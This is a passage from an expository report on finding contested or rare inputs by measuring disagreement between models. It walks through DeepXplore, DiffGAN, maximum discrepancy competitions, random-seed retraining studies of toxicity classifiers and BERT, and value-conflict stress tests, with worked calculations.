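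Generating contested requests is harder than avoiding undefined behavior in C, because the C standard specifies what it leaves undefined, while nobody has a list of contested requests for a generator to target. The two also differ because people can still disagree about a request even when a developer has written a clear rule for it. And although programmers can avoid undefined code, users will keep asking contested questions, such as what to tell a dying parent.

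### DeepXplore: changing an image until one model breaks away

With a neural network, a search can do better than random generation, because calculus shows how to change an input to get a given effect. DeepXplore, which Kexin Pei and colleagues published in 2017, starts from an image that every model in a panel labels the same way, say as a car. It picks one model, j, and alters the image x to increase this quantity:

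(sum of F_k(x) over all models k except j) − λ₁ F_j(x) + λ₂ f_n(x)

F_k(x) is model k's confidence that the image shows a car. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron (one of the network's internal units) that no test image has yet activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

The program uses gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats until model j gives a different label from the rest. Suppose three models each start at 90% confidence. With λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term left out, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the altered image leaves the other two models at 88% and 87% but brings model j down to 30%, the total rises to 1.45. If the alteration ruins the picture and brings all three down to 30%, the total falls to 0.3. The objective therefore favors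 images that split the models over images that no model can recognize.

The neuron term is based on a practice in software testing. Testers try to run every line of a program at least once, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Similarly, activating unused neurons is meant to lead the search to behaviour that earlier images did not trigger.

Nobody has to label the new image, because DeepXplore permits only changes that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as a change in lighting. But even a small change to a question about conduct can affect the right answer. In the case of the father with dementia whose wife died last year, changing just one word, from "last year" to "last night", may well change the right answer.

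DeepXplore also needs access to the models' internals, which outsiders don't have when a company offers its model only over the internet.

### DiffGAN: searching from the outside

In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) describe a search that needs only the probabilities a classifier gives for each label. They tested it on eight pairs of image classifiers, four for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and four for small colour photographs in ten categories from CIFAR-10. The members of each pair differed in structure, training data, training algorithm or settings, and their accuracies differed by 0.24 to 3.68 percentage points.

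A search is useful because an ordinary test set may contain few images on which two models disagree. For example, one pair of digit classifiers got 74 and 50 of the 10,000 test images wrong, so they can disagree on at most 124 images and perhaps on as few as 24. That is little material for finding out how they differ. Reusing adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool one particular model, doesn't help much either. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST in which only 18 of 10,000 such images made the two models under test disagree.

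DiffGAN generates new images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images look realistic. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained the GAN on the test images and on copies they had rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred or changed in brightness. One GAN can generate images for every pair of models that handles the same kind of image.

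The search then works on the lists of numbers, not on pixels:

1. Start with 100 random lists of 100 numbers each.
2. Combine some of the lists with each other and make small random changes to others.
3. Turn each list into an image and show it to both models.
4. Store every image to which the models give different labels.
5. Keep the lists with the best scores and repeat until the time runs out.

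Each list gets two scores. One measures how far its image is from those already stored, so that the search doesn't keep producing the same disagreement. The other is the distance between the two models' probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. The bonus is needed because distance alone doesn't show whether the labels differ. Suppose one model is 90% sure that an image shows a 3 and the other is 60% sure, and both give the rest of the probability to 8. The distance is 0.42 and both models answer "3". If they instead give 3 probabilities of 65% and 35%, the distance is still 0.42, but their labels differ, so the bonus raises the score to 1.42. Two predictions with the same top label are always less than 1 apart, so any image the models label differently scores higher than any image they label the same.

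In the same running time, DiffGAN found on average four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, an earlier tool that modifies existing images. DiffGAN's images were also more varied, and more of them were valid. Aghababaeyan and colleagues then used the images to train a program that predicts which of two classifiers to trust on a given input. This program chose more accurately than one trained on DRfuzz's images, so the disagreements contained usable information about where each model is weak.

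### Are invented inputs worth anything?

A generator can produce images that would never occur as real photographs or handwriting. If two models that read handwritten digits disagree about a meaningless smudge, a developer learns little about how they will perform on real mail. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore count an image as valid only if a human expert can recognize it and assign it to one of the categories.

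They apply two filters after the search. The first is the discriminator, which rejects images that it can tell from real ones. The second compares each generated image with the most similar real one and rejects the generated image if their structural similarity, a measure based on brightness, contrast and structure, is below 40%. They chose this threshold after labelling 1,000 generated images by hand as valid or invalid.

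Both filters favour images that resemble the data the researchers already had, so they are more likely to reject a legitimate image if it is unfamiliar. This is a drawback when the purpose is to find rare inputs. The definition of validity also excludes an image that some experts read as a 3 and others as an 8, because experts can't reliably assign it to a category. That is reasonable for digits, but like Csmith's restriction to well-defined programs, it removes the cases on which competent judges differ.

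An evaluator can avoid the problem by searching a large collection of real inputs rather than inventing new ones, but the search is then limited to that collection. Some vision scientists instead use strange images deliberately.

### Competitions between models of human vision

Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli introduced the maximum differentiation competition in 2008 to compare models of perceptual quantities, such as how good a picture looks to people. Their procedure alters an image to make two versions that get the same quality score from one model. One version is altered to raise the rival model's score as far as possible, and the other to lower it as far as possible. If people comparing the two see a clear difference in quality, the model that scored them equally is wrong. If they see none, the evidence counts against the rival. One such pair can be strong evidence against one of the models,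 whereas most ordinary images would fit both.

Kede Ma and colleagues extended this to groups of models in work published in 2020, choosing the images from a large existing collection. Later versions are usually called maximum discrepancy competitions. The evaluator takes the K inputs on which two models' outputs differ most, has people judge only those inputs, and repeats this for every pair of models to rank them.

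Tal Golan and colleagues applied similar reasoning to object recognition in 2020. They generated "controversial stimuli", images that two networks confidently classify differently. For example, one network might be sure that an image shows a 3 while another is sure that it shows a 7. They then asked people what they saw. Networks that had learned what images of each class look like matched people's answers better than networks that had learned only to assign labels, though none fully explained those answers.

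The images can look unnatural without undermining the test, because the networks are being tested as theories of human vision, which should cover odd images as well as ordinary ones. People's answers are the ground truth because they are what the theory is supposed to predict. If half the viewers see a 3 and half see a 7, that split is itself a result, and a good model should reproduce it. Chatbot developers, however, usually want a good answer rather than a prediction of how people would divide.

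### Eight chatbots compared on a few hundred answers

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) extends the competition to chatbots and compares eight models in scientific knowledge, mathematics, writing and coding.

For each skill they took 3,000 instructions from existing datasets and had three commercial models rewrite them over ten rounds, which gave 30,000 new instructions. All eight models answered the instructions. For each pair of models i and j, a program then chose the instruction x with the lowest value of

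similarity(answer of i, answer of j) + λ × similarity(x, instructions already chosen)

and repeated this until it had ten. The first term finds answers that differ. The second keeps the ten instructions from resembling one another, with λ setting its weight. Both use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Without the second term, four of the ten instructions on a sample writing list asked for poems.

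Eight models form 28 pairs, so each skill required 280 human judgments, regardless of the pool's size. The program made 840,000 automatic comparisons per skill to select the instructions for these judgments. The judges were 13 graduate students in computer science, who saw an instruction with two answers and chose the better one or declared a tie.

Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, converted the verdicts into a ranking. It calculates each model's expected result from the current ratings, then changes the model's rating by 4 times the actual result minus the expected result. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Between equally rated models, the winner gains 2 points and a tie changes nothing. A model 100 points ahead has an expected result of 0.64, so it loses 0.56 points if it ties.

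GPT-4-Turbo came first with 1,132 points and Vicuna-13B last with 894. The first five places matched those on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous chatbots, which uses far more judgments. The comparison is still informative about the method, although all eight models are now obsolete.

Mathematics allows a stricter check because GSM8K, a standard test with an answer key, measures each model's accuracy independently. Feng and colleagues ranked seven of the models, using four methods to choose ten problems per pair. The rank correlations below, calculated from their published rankings, compare them with the models' order on GSM8K; a value of 1 is a perfect match.

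| How the ten problems per pair were chosen | Rank correlation with GSM8K accuracy | Place of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum discrepancy | 0.96 | 1st |
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 2nd |
| At random | 0.79 | 1st |
| Cross-entropy | 0.68 | 4th |

KL divergence and cross-entropy measure the difference between two models' probabilities. Maximum discrepancy ranked the models correctly except that it swapped the last two, whose accuracies were 11.3% and 13.5%. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version that the method "reliably achieves" the correct ranking. A single trial with seven models is weak evidence of reliability, especially as another random draw could have done better or worse.

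The ranking also hardly changed when the researchers used fewer instructions. With more than five per pair, it correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from all ten for every skill. But the smaller sets are part of the larger one, so some agreement was inevitable.

Another reason for caution is that the ten largest differences may not favour the same model as the full set of disagreements, which ranks two models correctly when there is an answer key. Those ten are a tiny and unusual part of the set. A larger pool could make the problem worse, because the least similar answers among 30,000 may include one that is cut off or evades the task. Feng and colleagues found some cases in which GPT-4-Turbo lost because it didn't respond directly to the instruction, which they call "laziness".

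### What the largest differences were about

In mathematics, the selected answers differed because one model made an error in its reasoning or arithmetic. In writing, most of the selected instructions were open-ended, and the judges tended to prefer long, detailed answers. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 455 words, while those of ChatGLM3-6B, which came last in writing, averaged 221.

One published list of ten writing instructions illustrates what the method selects. The first is a request to discuss, from several standpoints, whether the widespread use of self-driving vehicles on public roads is justifiable. The other nine include requests for a mnemonic, the sheet music of a Mongolian tune, a mascot for an environmental campaign and a scene with Greek gods. Only the first is about a clearly contested matter, and even it calls for a survey of opinions, which a model can write well or badly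 without taking a side.

This is weak evidence about how often a search would find contested inputs, since Feng and colleagues weren't looking for them. When they had models rewrite the science and mathematics instructions, they asked for "reasonable" and "unambiguous" ones. For writing, they did ask for rarer scenarios with practical significance, but to test writing ability.

Judges in such a competition can also count a contested judgment as a defect. For example, Feng and colleagues count it as a failure that GPT-4-Turbo called the chemist Rosalind Franklin's work "underappreciated". They object that her work now receives recognition and praise, and they advise developers to keep controversial responses to a minimum. The search found a real difference between two models, but not necessarily a mistake, because historians could reasonably argue about whether Franklin has received enough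 credit.

Similarity scores may miss some contested inputs. "You should tell your father the truth each time" and "You should not tell your father the truth each time" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them closer together than two poems about the same bicycle. Feng and colleagues found nearly the same ranking for writing with two other similarity measures, one of them a judgment by GPT-4, but a stable ranking doesn't show that a measure detects opposite advice.

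### Where contested inputs end up: ties and split votes

Feng and colleagues distinguish ties in which both answers are good in different ways from ties in which both are bad in different ways. Either result is informative about the two models, but the rating system records both as 0.5. This doesn't harm a ranking, but it discards the information most useful to someone who wants to know whether an input has several acceptable answers.

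Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, measured how ordering prompts by disagreement affects the number of ties. They took 100 prompts from each of several datasets, had pairs of small models answer them, and collected verdicts from up to ten people per experiment. They then compared the number of ties among the 20% of prompts on which the models differed most to the number among a random 20%.

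| Pair of models | Ordered by KL divergence | Ordered by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of Flan-T5 | −54.6% | −51.2% |
| Two sizes of Dolly | −22.4% | −6.8% |
| Flan-T5 and Dolly | +1.4% | −9.9% |

The method worked well for one family of models, less well for another, and hardly at all for models from different families. Boubdir and colleagues explain that people can already tell models from different families apart more easily, so there are fewer ties to remove. A panel of chatbots from several companies resembles this last case.

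How they calculate disagreement probably matters too. Their scores compare the probabilities that each model gave to the successive words of its own answer, so they measure whether the two models were confident at different points, regardless of the answers' content. If one model answers "yes" and the other "no", each with 90% probability, the KL divergence is zero.

The definition of a tie matters just as much. Boubdir and colleagues record a tie when people choose "both good" or "both bad", and also when votes split evenly or nearly evenly. A tie can therefore mean that people are indifferent or that they firmly disagree, and only firm disagreement suggests a contested input. On average, people in the study agreed with one another about 70% of the time, so divided votes can't have been rare.

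A method that reduces ties may therefore rank contested inputs lower. An evaluator looking for contested inputs could use the same data to find prompts where the answers differ greatly but the votes are still divided. That would require keeping every individual vote and still letting voters say that both answers are good or both are bad.

### Reward models and the choice of judge

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, so two reward models that rank answers differently will produce different chatbots.

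The test compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five answers each. Five answers form ten pairs, so there were 10,000 pairs to choose from. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, Luo and colleagues calculated, for reward models A and B and answers 1 and 2,

| [A(1) − A(2)] − [B(1) − B(2)] |

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 while reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the discrepancy is |(0.9 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.6)| = 1.0. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers took the ten cases with the largest discrepancies, 450 in all, and asked the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better, with no ties allowed.

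The best reward model agreed with Claude, the judge, on 91.6% of its cases and the worst on 24.9%. In each case two reward models preferred different answers and the judge had to pick one, so exactly one of the two agreed with the judge, and the average agreement over all the models has to be 50%. The ten reported rates average 49.9%. Because the rates cover only disagreements, they provide very little information about how often a model is right when the models agree, and the 24.9% doesn't mean that the worst model prefers the worse answer three times out of four in ordinary use.

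The ranking differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark for reward models, where the model that came last in the competition did markedly better. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can overestimate how well a model handles new cases. Their rescaling may also have contributed to the difference. If one extremely low score stretches a model's range, most of its other scores are close together after rescaling, and its preferences look weak. The largest discrepancies will then be those where the rival has a strong preference, and a strong preference is more likely to be right.

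Search cut the number of judgments from 10,000 to 450. Interpreting the 450 disagreements still depended on an outside judge, Claude, so Luo and colleagues checked its verdicts on 200 of the pairs. Two other chatbots agreed with Claude on 95% and 96% of them, and the majority verdict of three language-technology researchers agreed with Claude's on 94.5%.

Such high agreement suggests that most of these disputes had a clear winner. If the researchers' majority matched Claude half the time on evenly contested pairs and always on the rest, 94.5% agreement would mean that about 11% of the pairs were contested. The true share could be higher, because the three researchers and Claude may have similar values or tastes, and because a majority vote doesn't show when the researchers split two to one. The prompts also came largely from tests with right answers, such as school mathematics and programming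 tasks, so a pool of personal and political questions might give a very different figure.

Even when a judge clearly prefers one answer, that preference may depend on the judge's instructions. Luo and colleagues describe a dispute over the question "What will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff?" Both answers said that the other lemmings would not follow and traced the myth of mass suicide to a 1958 Disney film. One reward model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the fuller one, so Luo and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias towards short answers. But they had instructed Claude to value both conciseness and depth, and to find the best balance between information and readability. Someone in a hurry could follow the same instructions and choose the shorter answer.

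The judge's preferences can then pass into other models. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model on 4,500 disputes labeled with Claude's verdicts. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its safety score fell from 78.0% to 76.4%. They attribute the fall to the small size and narrow coverage of the training set.

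## Retraining experiments: identical training, different random seeds

If chatbots from two companies answer a question differently, the cause could be the training text, the size of the networks or the rules each company wrote. In retraining experiments, researchers rule out these causes by training the same network on the same labelled examples several times and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the training program's random choices. In most of these experiments, the seed determines the starting values of the network's last layer and the order of the training examples.

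When two copies disagree about whether a sentence is toxic, the seed explains why one copy and not the other calls it toxic. Something about the sentence, such as a rare construction or inconsistent labels on similar sentences, must also have allowed training to produce either verdict. The disagreement can't come from different instructions about values, because every copy learns from the same labels. It also can't come from variation between runs of the same copy, because a finished classifier gives the same verdict each time it reads the same sentence.

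### Forty copies of a toxicity classifier

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, ran this experiment on classifiers that flag toxic comments. They compared eight popular toxicity detectors and chose the most accurate as their reference model. They then trained its underlying network 40 times on 4,601 sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset in which most of the toxic sentences contain no slurs or swearing. They discarded the five copies whose error was too far above the reference model's and kept the other 35.

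*Arbitrariness*, the share of test sentences on which at least two copies conflict, was 34.2%. Average pairwise disagreement, the chance that two random copies conflict on a random sentence, was 8.3%. Gomez and colleagues repeated the test with 20 copies of a smaller network, trained on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection. They kept 16 of them, which had an arbitrariness of 23.9% and an average pairwise disagreement of 6.9%.

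| Source of test sentences | Any conflict, 35 copies | Average pair, 35 copies | Any conflict, 16 copies | Average pair, 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateExplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The two measures are far apart because one dissenting copy out of 35 is enough to make a sentence count as arbitrary. Gomez and colleagues calculate that the copies split 86% to 14% on the average disputed sentence, or roughly 30 to 5. This is much less even than the coin flip to which they compare such a verdict, since a fair coin would split 35 copies about 17 to 18. Adding copies also can't lower arbitrariness, so part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9% may come from comparing a group of 35 copies with a group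 of 16. The pairwise figures allow a fairer comparison.

The copies were equally good, but they probably made mostly the same errors on DynaHate. The reference model got 83.4% of the ToxiGen sentences right but only 58.1% of those from DynaHate, whose makers designed it to fool such models. If the copies did about as well, each was wrong on about 41.9% of the DynaHate sentences. Two copies that disagree on 8.4% of them would then both be wrong on (2 × 41.9 − 8.4)/2 = 37.7%, so the two copies would share about 90% of their errors.

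Gomez and colleagues object to the randomness itself, whatever its extent. In their view, a 34% conflict rate violates due process and freedom of expression if it comes from the seed, but would not if it came from clear and explainable differences in decision-making. They add that detecting the problem requires comparing a deployed model with other models.

### Clear and unclear sentences

Two more datasets, WikiDetox and Measuring Hate Speech, include the verdicts of individual annotators. Gomez and colleagues called a sentence clear if all annotators agreed and unclear if at least one dissented. The copies tended to disagree more on the unclear sentences, even though their training included no information about how annotators divided, but they also disagreed considerably on the clear ones. The 40 copies of the first classifier gave conflicting verdicts on 26.5% of all WikiDetox comments.

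The division into clear and unclear is crude. Each WikiDetox comment had between 8 and 46 annotators, so a single slip among 46 people can make a comment unclear. In Measuring Hate Speech the number ranged from 1 to 815, and a comment with one annotator always counts as clear. Both problems can put comments in the wrong group, so the real difference between comments that divide people and comments that don't may be larger than the one Gomez and colleagues found.

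Disagreement between copies is therefore somewhat useful for filtering for contested inputs. But the copies haven't learned different values, even when they split on a sentence that also divides people. When they split on a sentence that people agree on, at least some of them are simply wrong.

### Equal on the ordinary test, far apart on rare sentences

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had seen the same pattern earlier in tests of grammar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples.

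McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. In the training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", even though the words are the same. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

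The worst and the best copy therefore disagreed on 66% of the swaps, compared with about 7% of ordinary examples for an average pair. This is good evidence that disagreement can help find rare inputs. However, every swap has a definite right answer, so an evaluator would discover a fault in how the models handle grammar, not a conflict of values. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies, which found that they had learned two separate kinds of solution. One group used sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

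The 100 copies split exactly in half on only eight of the 9,815 ordinary examples. In one of these, the task was to determine whether "152 judges and lawyers showed up" follows from a statement that more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries were present. All 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong, which made up about a third of an average copy's errors. Some of these examples arguably had incorrect labels, while others required knowledge such as the length of a forearm.

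D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. These models may behave differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural fault. If doctors draw ink marks around the skin lesions they consider cancerous, for example, a model trained on photographs of those lesions gains accuracy by relying on the ink, so every copy can be expected to do the same. Retraining reveals underspecification, because the copies fail in different ways, but it doesn't reveal a structural fault that all of them share.

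D'Amour and colleagues also varied the seed used in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They took five versions of BERT pretrained with different seeds and trained each one 20 times on the task of McCoy and colleagues. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on sentences with spelling mistakes, negations or misleading word overlap. The correlation between a model's ordinary score and its score on McCoy's type of sentence was only 0.07. The pretraining seed also separately affected the results. The copies of each classifier in the toxicity experiment shared one pretrained network, so retraining from the beginning would probably have produced more conflicts than Gomez and colleagues counted.

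D'Amour and colleagues also trained 20 copies to rate the similarity of two sentences, then looked for the main pattern in how the copies' ratings differed. That pattern accounted for 22% of the variation and, at least at its extremes, followed gender stereotypes about jobs. Only some copies treated "man" and "nurse" as a contradiction. The seed alone produced this split, but an evaluator who saw it between two companies' models might conclude that the companies had different policies on gender.

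Changing the random seed can affect a model's scores as much as changing its design. On a separate test of stereotypes, the overall scores of the five BERT versions spanned 3.35 points. The top six models in the test's public ranking spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, design and training data.

### Repeats with newer models

All these networks are small by current standards. The larger of the two in the toxicity experiment has about 355 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because they take so much computing power.

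Some recent retraining experiments still use older networks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained five copies of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on each of 13 language tasks. Two copies gave the same answer to 98.1% of the examples when judging film reviews, but to only 67.6% in a task about causes and effects. The low figure is misleading because the five copies weren't equally good at that task. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. A set of yes-or-no reading questions is a better example of predictive multiplicity. Accuracy on those questions varied by only 0.24 points, yet two copies disagreed on 5.2% of them on average.

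A difference in score between two copies may come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training a small BERT model 1,000 times on one task. The copies' test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the variation depended on which examples were in the test. For a larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between the copies, so an evaluator can't assume that copies are equally good without checking.

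Some evidence also comes from models that write answers. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters received a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed used in its last training stage. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal rates of 1-billion-parameter models on individual prompts correlate at 0.984 between copies from one pretraining run, 0.811 between runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differ too. When two companies' models differ in what they refuse, some of the differences may therefore have nothing to do with either company's rules.

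Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models trained with different seeds predicted the next word at different points in training. The predictions diverged early on, then converged again in larger models but never in smaller ones. Agreement was less reliable on infrequent words. If current chatbots follow this pattern, the seed matters less overall, but its remaining effects are concentrated on the unusual inputs that evaluators hope to find through disagreement.

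### How noisy labels admit more models

Label noise can make it harder to distinguish good models from slightly worse ones. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ρ, below one half, regardless of the input. A model with a true error rate of e seems to be wrong either when it errs and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Its measured error is therefore

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

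With ρ = 20%, a model with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%, and one with a true error of 11.5% has a measured error of 26.9%. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9. If the Rashomon set includes models with errors within one point of the better model's, the worse model now enters the set. The measured errors also become less precise. On 1,000 examples, the better model's standard error rises from 0.95 to 1.39 points.

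*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* traces a longer route from noise to many good models:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample of data to another.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler family of models.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of all the models comes close to the best one.

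The evidence for the last step comes from 19 datasets and a proof for decision trees under certain assumptions. A larger share of good models needn't mean a larger number of them, since the simpler family contains fewer models. The argument also depends on the analyst switching to the simpler family, which someone who retrains a fixed network doesn't do. The paper therefore adds a shorter argument, which doesn't require the switch, that the predictions of the good models tend to differ more from one another as labels get noisier.

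*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states the theory more strongly, as an explanation of how noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect. Noise can't be the only cause in language models. The right label for a sentence with its subject and object swapped is clear, but the copies of BERT still disagreed, probably because their training data did little to favor grammar over the shortcut.

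Contested inputs can produce label noise. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of joke about religion toxic. A majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators will label such a joke toxic 65% of the time and not toxic 35% of the time, so similar jokes in the training data end up with opposite labels. The seed may then determine how a copy classifies a new joke of that kind. This could explain why the toxicity classifiers disagreed more often on inputs that annotators disagreed about, but Gomez and colleagues didn't test it.

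Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) argue instead, in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, that if all good models make the same error, the cause is noise in the data, while disagreement includes the cases that more data or a better model could settle. In their experiment on synthetic data, the region of disagreement stayed in the same place at different levels of label noise. The argument assumes a family of models flexible enough for the task. BERT doesn't seem to have met that condition, since some of the examples that all 100 copies got wrong were correctly labeled and required knowledge of the world.

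### Reconciling two models

More labels can remove part of the disagreement between models. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested a procedure called Reconcile, which Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein had introduced. It takes two models that predict probabilities and works as follows:

1. Find the inputs on which the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount ε.
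2. Separate the inputs where model 1 gives the higher probability from those where model 2 does.
3. Within these groups, compare each model's average prediction with the actual share of positive labels.
4. Where a model's average is clearly wrong for a group, shift its predictions for that group toward the actual share.
5. Repeat until the disputed inputs make up less than a chosen share α of the data.

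For example, suppose model 1 gives each of 200 comments a 70% chance of being toxic, model 2 gives each 40%, and reviewers label 45% of them toxic. Model 1 is 25 points too high, so the procedure lowers its predictions to 45%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and label, falls by 0.25² = 0.0625 on these comments. Two clearly different averages can't both match the labels, so a large enough disagreement always allows a correction that makes one model more accurate. If the models start with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, the procedure needs at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections.

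Behzad and colleagues applied it to pairs of similarly accurate models on five standard datasets, including COMPAS, and reported that the models quickly became almost identical in all their predictions.

This helps a company that wants consistent decisions, but it can hide contested inputs. In the example, the corrected models give the comments probabilities of 45% and 40%. If the system removes comments above 50%, both models now leave all 200 in place, so their verdicts never conflict, even if the reviewers are almost evenly divided on each comment. But the 45% could also arise if 90 of the comments were plainly toxic and the other 110 plainly harmless. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs several reviewers' verdicts on each comment.

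A majority vote among copies is simpler and needs no extra labels. If each copy independently has a 14% chance of dissenting on a sentence, a vote of nine copies returns the dissenting verdict about 0.4% of the time. If the chance is 50%, the vote is as arbitrary as a single copy's verdict.

### What copies of one model can't show

Retraining can't show how separately developed models with different specifications will differ. Suppose one company allows people to use slurs about their own group and another bans those slurs everywhere. If each company trained 40 copies of its classifier on labels that follow its rule, and the copies learned the rule well, each company's copies would agree with one another about these slurs. The conflict would appear only when someone compared the two companies' models.

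Retraining experiments provide a baseline for comparing models from different companies. If two copies of one classifier, trained with different seeds, label 8% of sentences differently, and two companies' classifiers label 20% differently, the seed could account for part of the 20%. The rest may come from the companies' data, network designs or rules, and retraining one company's model wouldn't separate these causes. The 8% would apply only to that kind of classifier and that set of test sentences. Chatbots need their own baseline, and outsiders generally lack the data and computing power to retrain a commercial chatbot.

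## Observation of frontier models on requests that set two values against each other

To learn how different companies' models differ over values, an evaluator has to ask separately developed models the same questions. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this early on with a survey called MoralChoice. All 28 models in the survey are obsolete, but it included precautions that are missing from later, larger studies.

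### A survey of moral dilemmas in 2023

Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In 687 questions one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 are dilemmas in which both actions may be wrong. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had a language model write more in the same style, and reviewed the results themselves. Three annotators judged each clear case, but the only evidence that people would disagree about the dilemmas is the researchers' own view.

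A model's choice can depend on how the question is worded or which option comes first, so the researchers asked every question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the actions. For the dilemmas, they collected ten answers to each form, so a model's preference is based on up to 60 answers. A model that always picks the first option chooses each action 50% of the time, the same as one that answers at random, and a separate consistency measure distinguishes the two.

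Most models had no settled preference in the dilemmas. Seven did, and on average they split their answers about 80 to 20. Four of these seven (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to prefer the same actions, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two. For example, when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, all four strongly preferred to refuse. Informed people disagree deeply about that request, but a panel of these four models would have had a disagreement score near zero. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced the shared choices.

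The models also split on some of the clear cases. For instance, at least seven of the 28 strongly preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game. An evaluator using disagreement to find contested inputs in 2023 would have missed the assisted-suicide question and flagged the basketball one.

### Building requests from pairs of values

The largest study of this kind generates so many conflicts that some of them divide even similar models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, began with a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had drawn from Claude's conversations with users. The list includes "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", for example. The procedure has six steps:

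1. Draw 150,000 random pairs of values, out of about 5.5 million possible pairs.
2. Have a language model write a question for each pair that a user might ask and that can't be answered without a trade-off between the two values.
3. Have the model rewrite the question twice, each time leaning extremely towards one of the values.
4. Give the requests to twelve models and collect their answers.
5. Have Claude 4 Opus write a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour).
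6. Have a model place each of the twelve answers on both scales.

Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote some of the requests. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 of a possible 450,000 requests remained.

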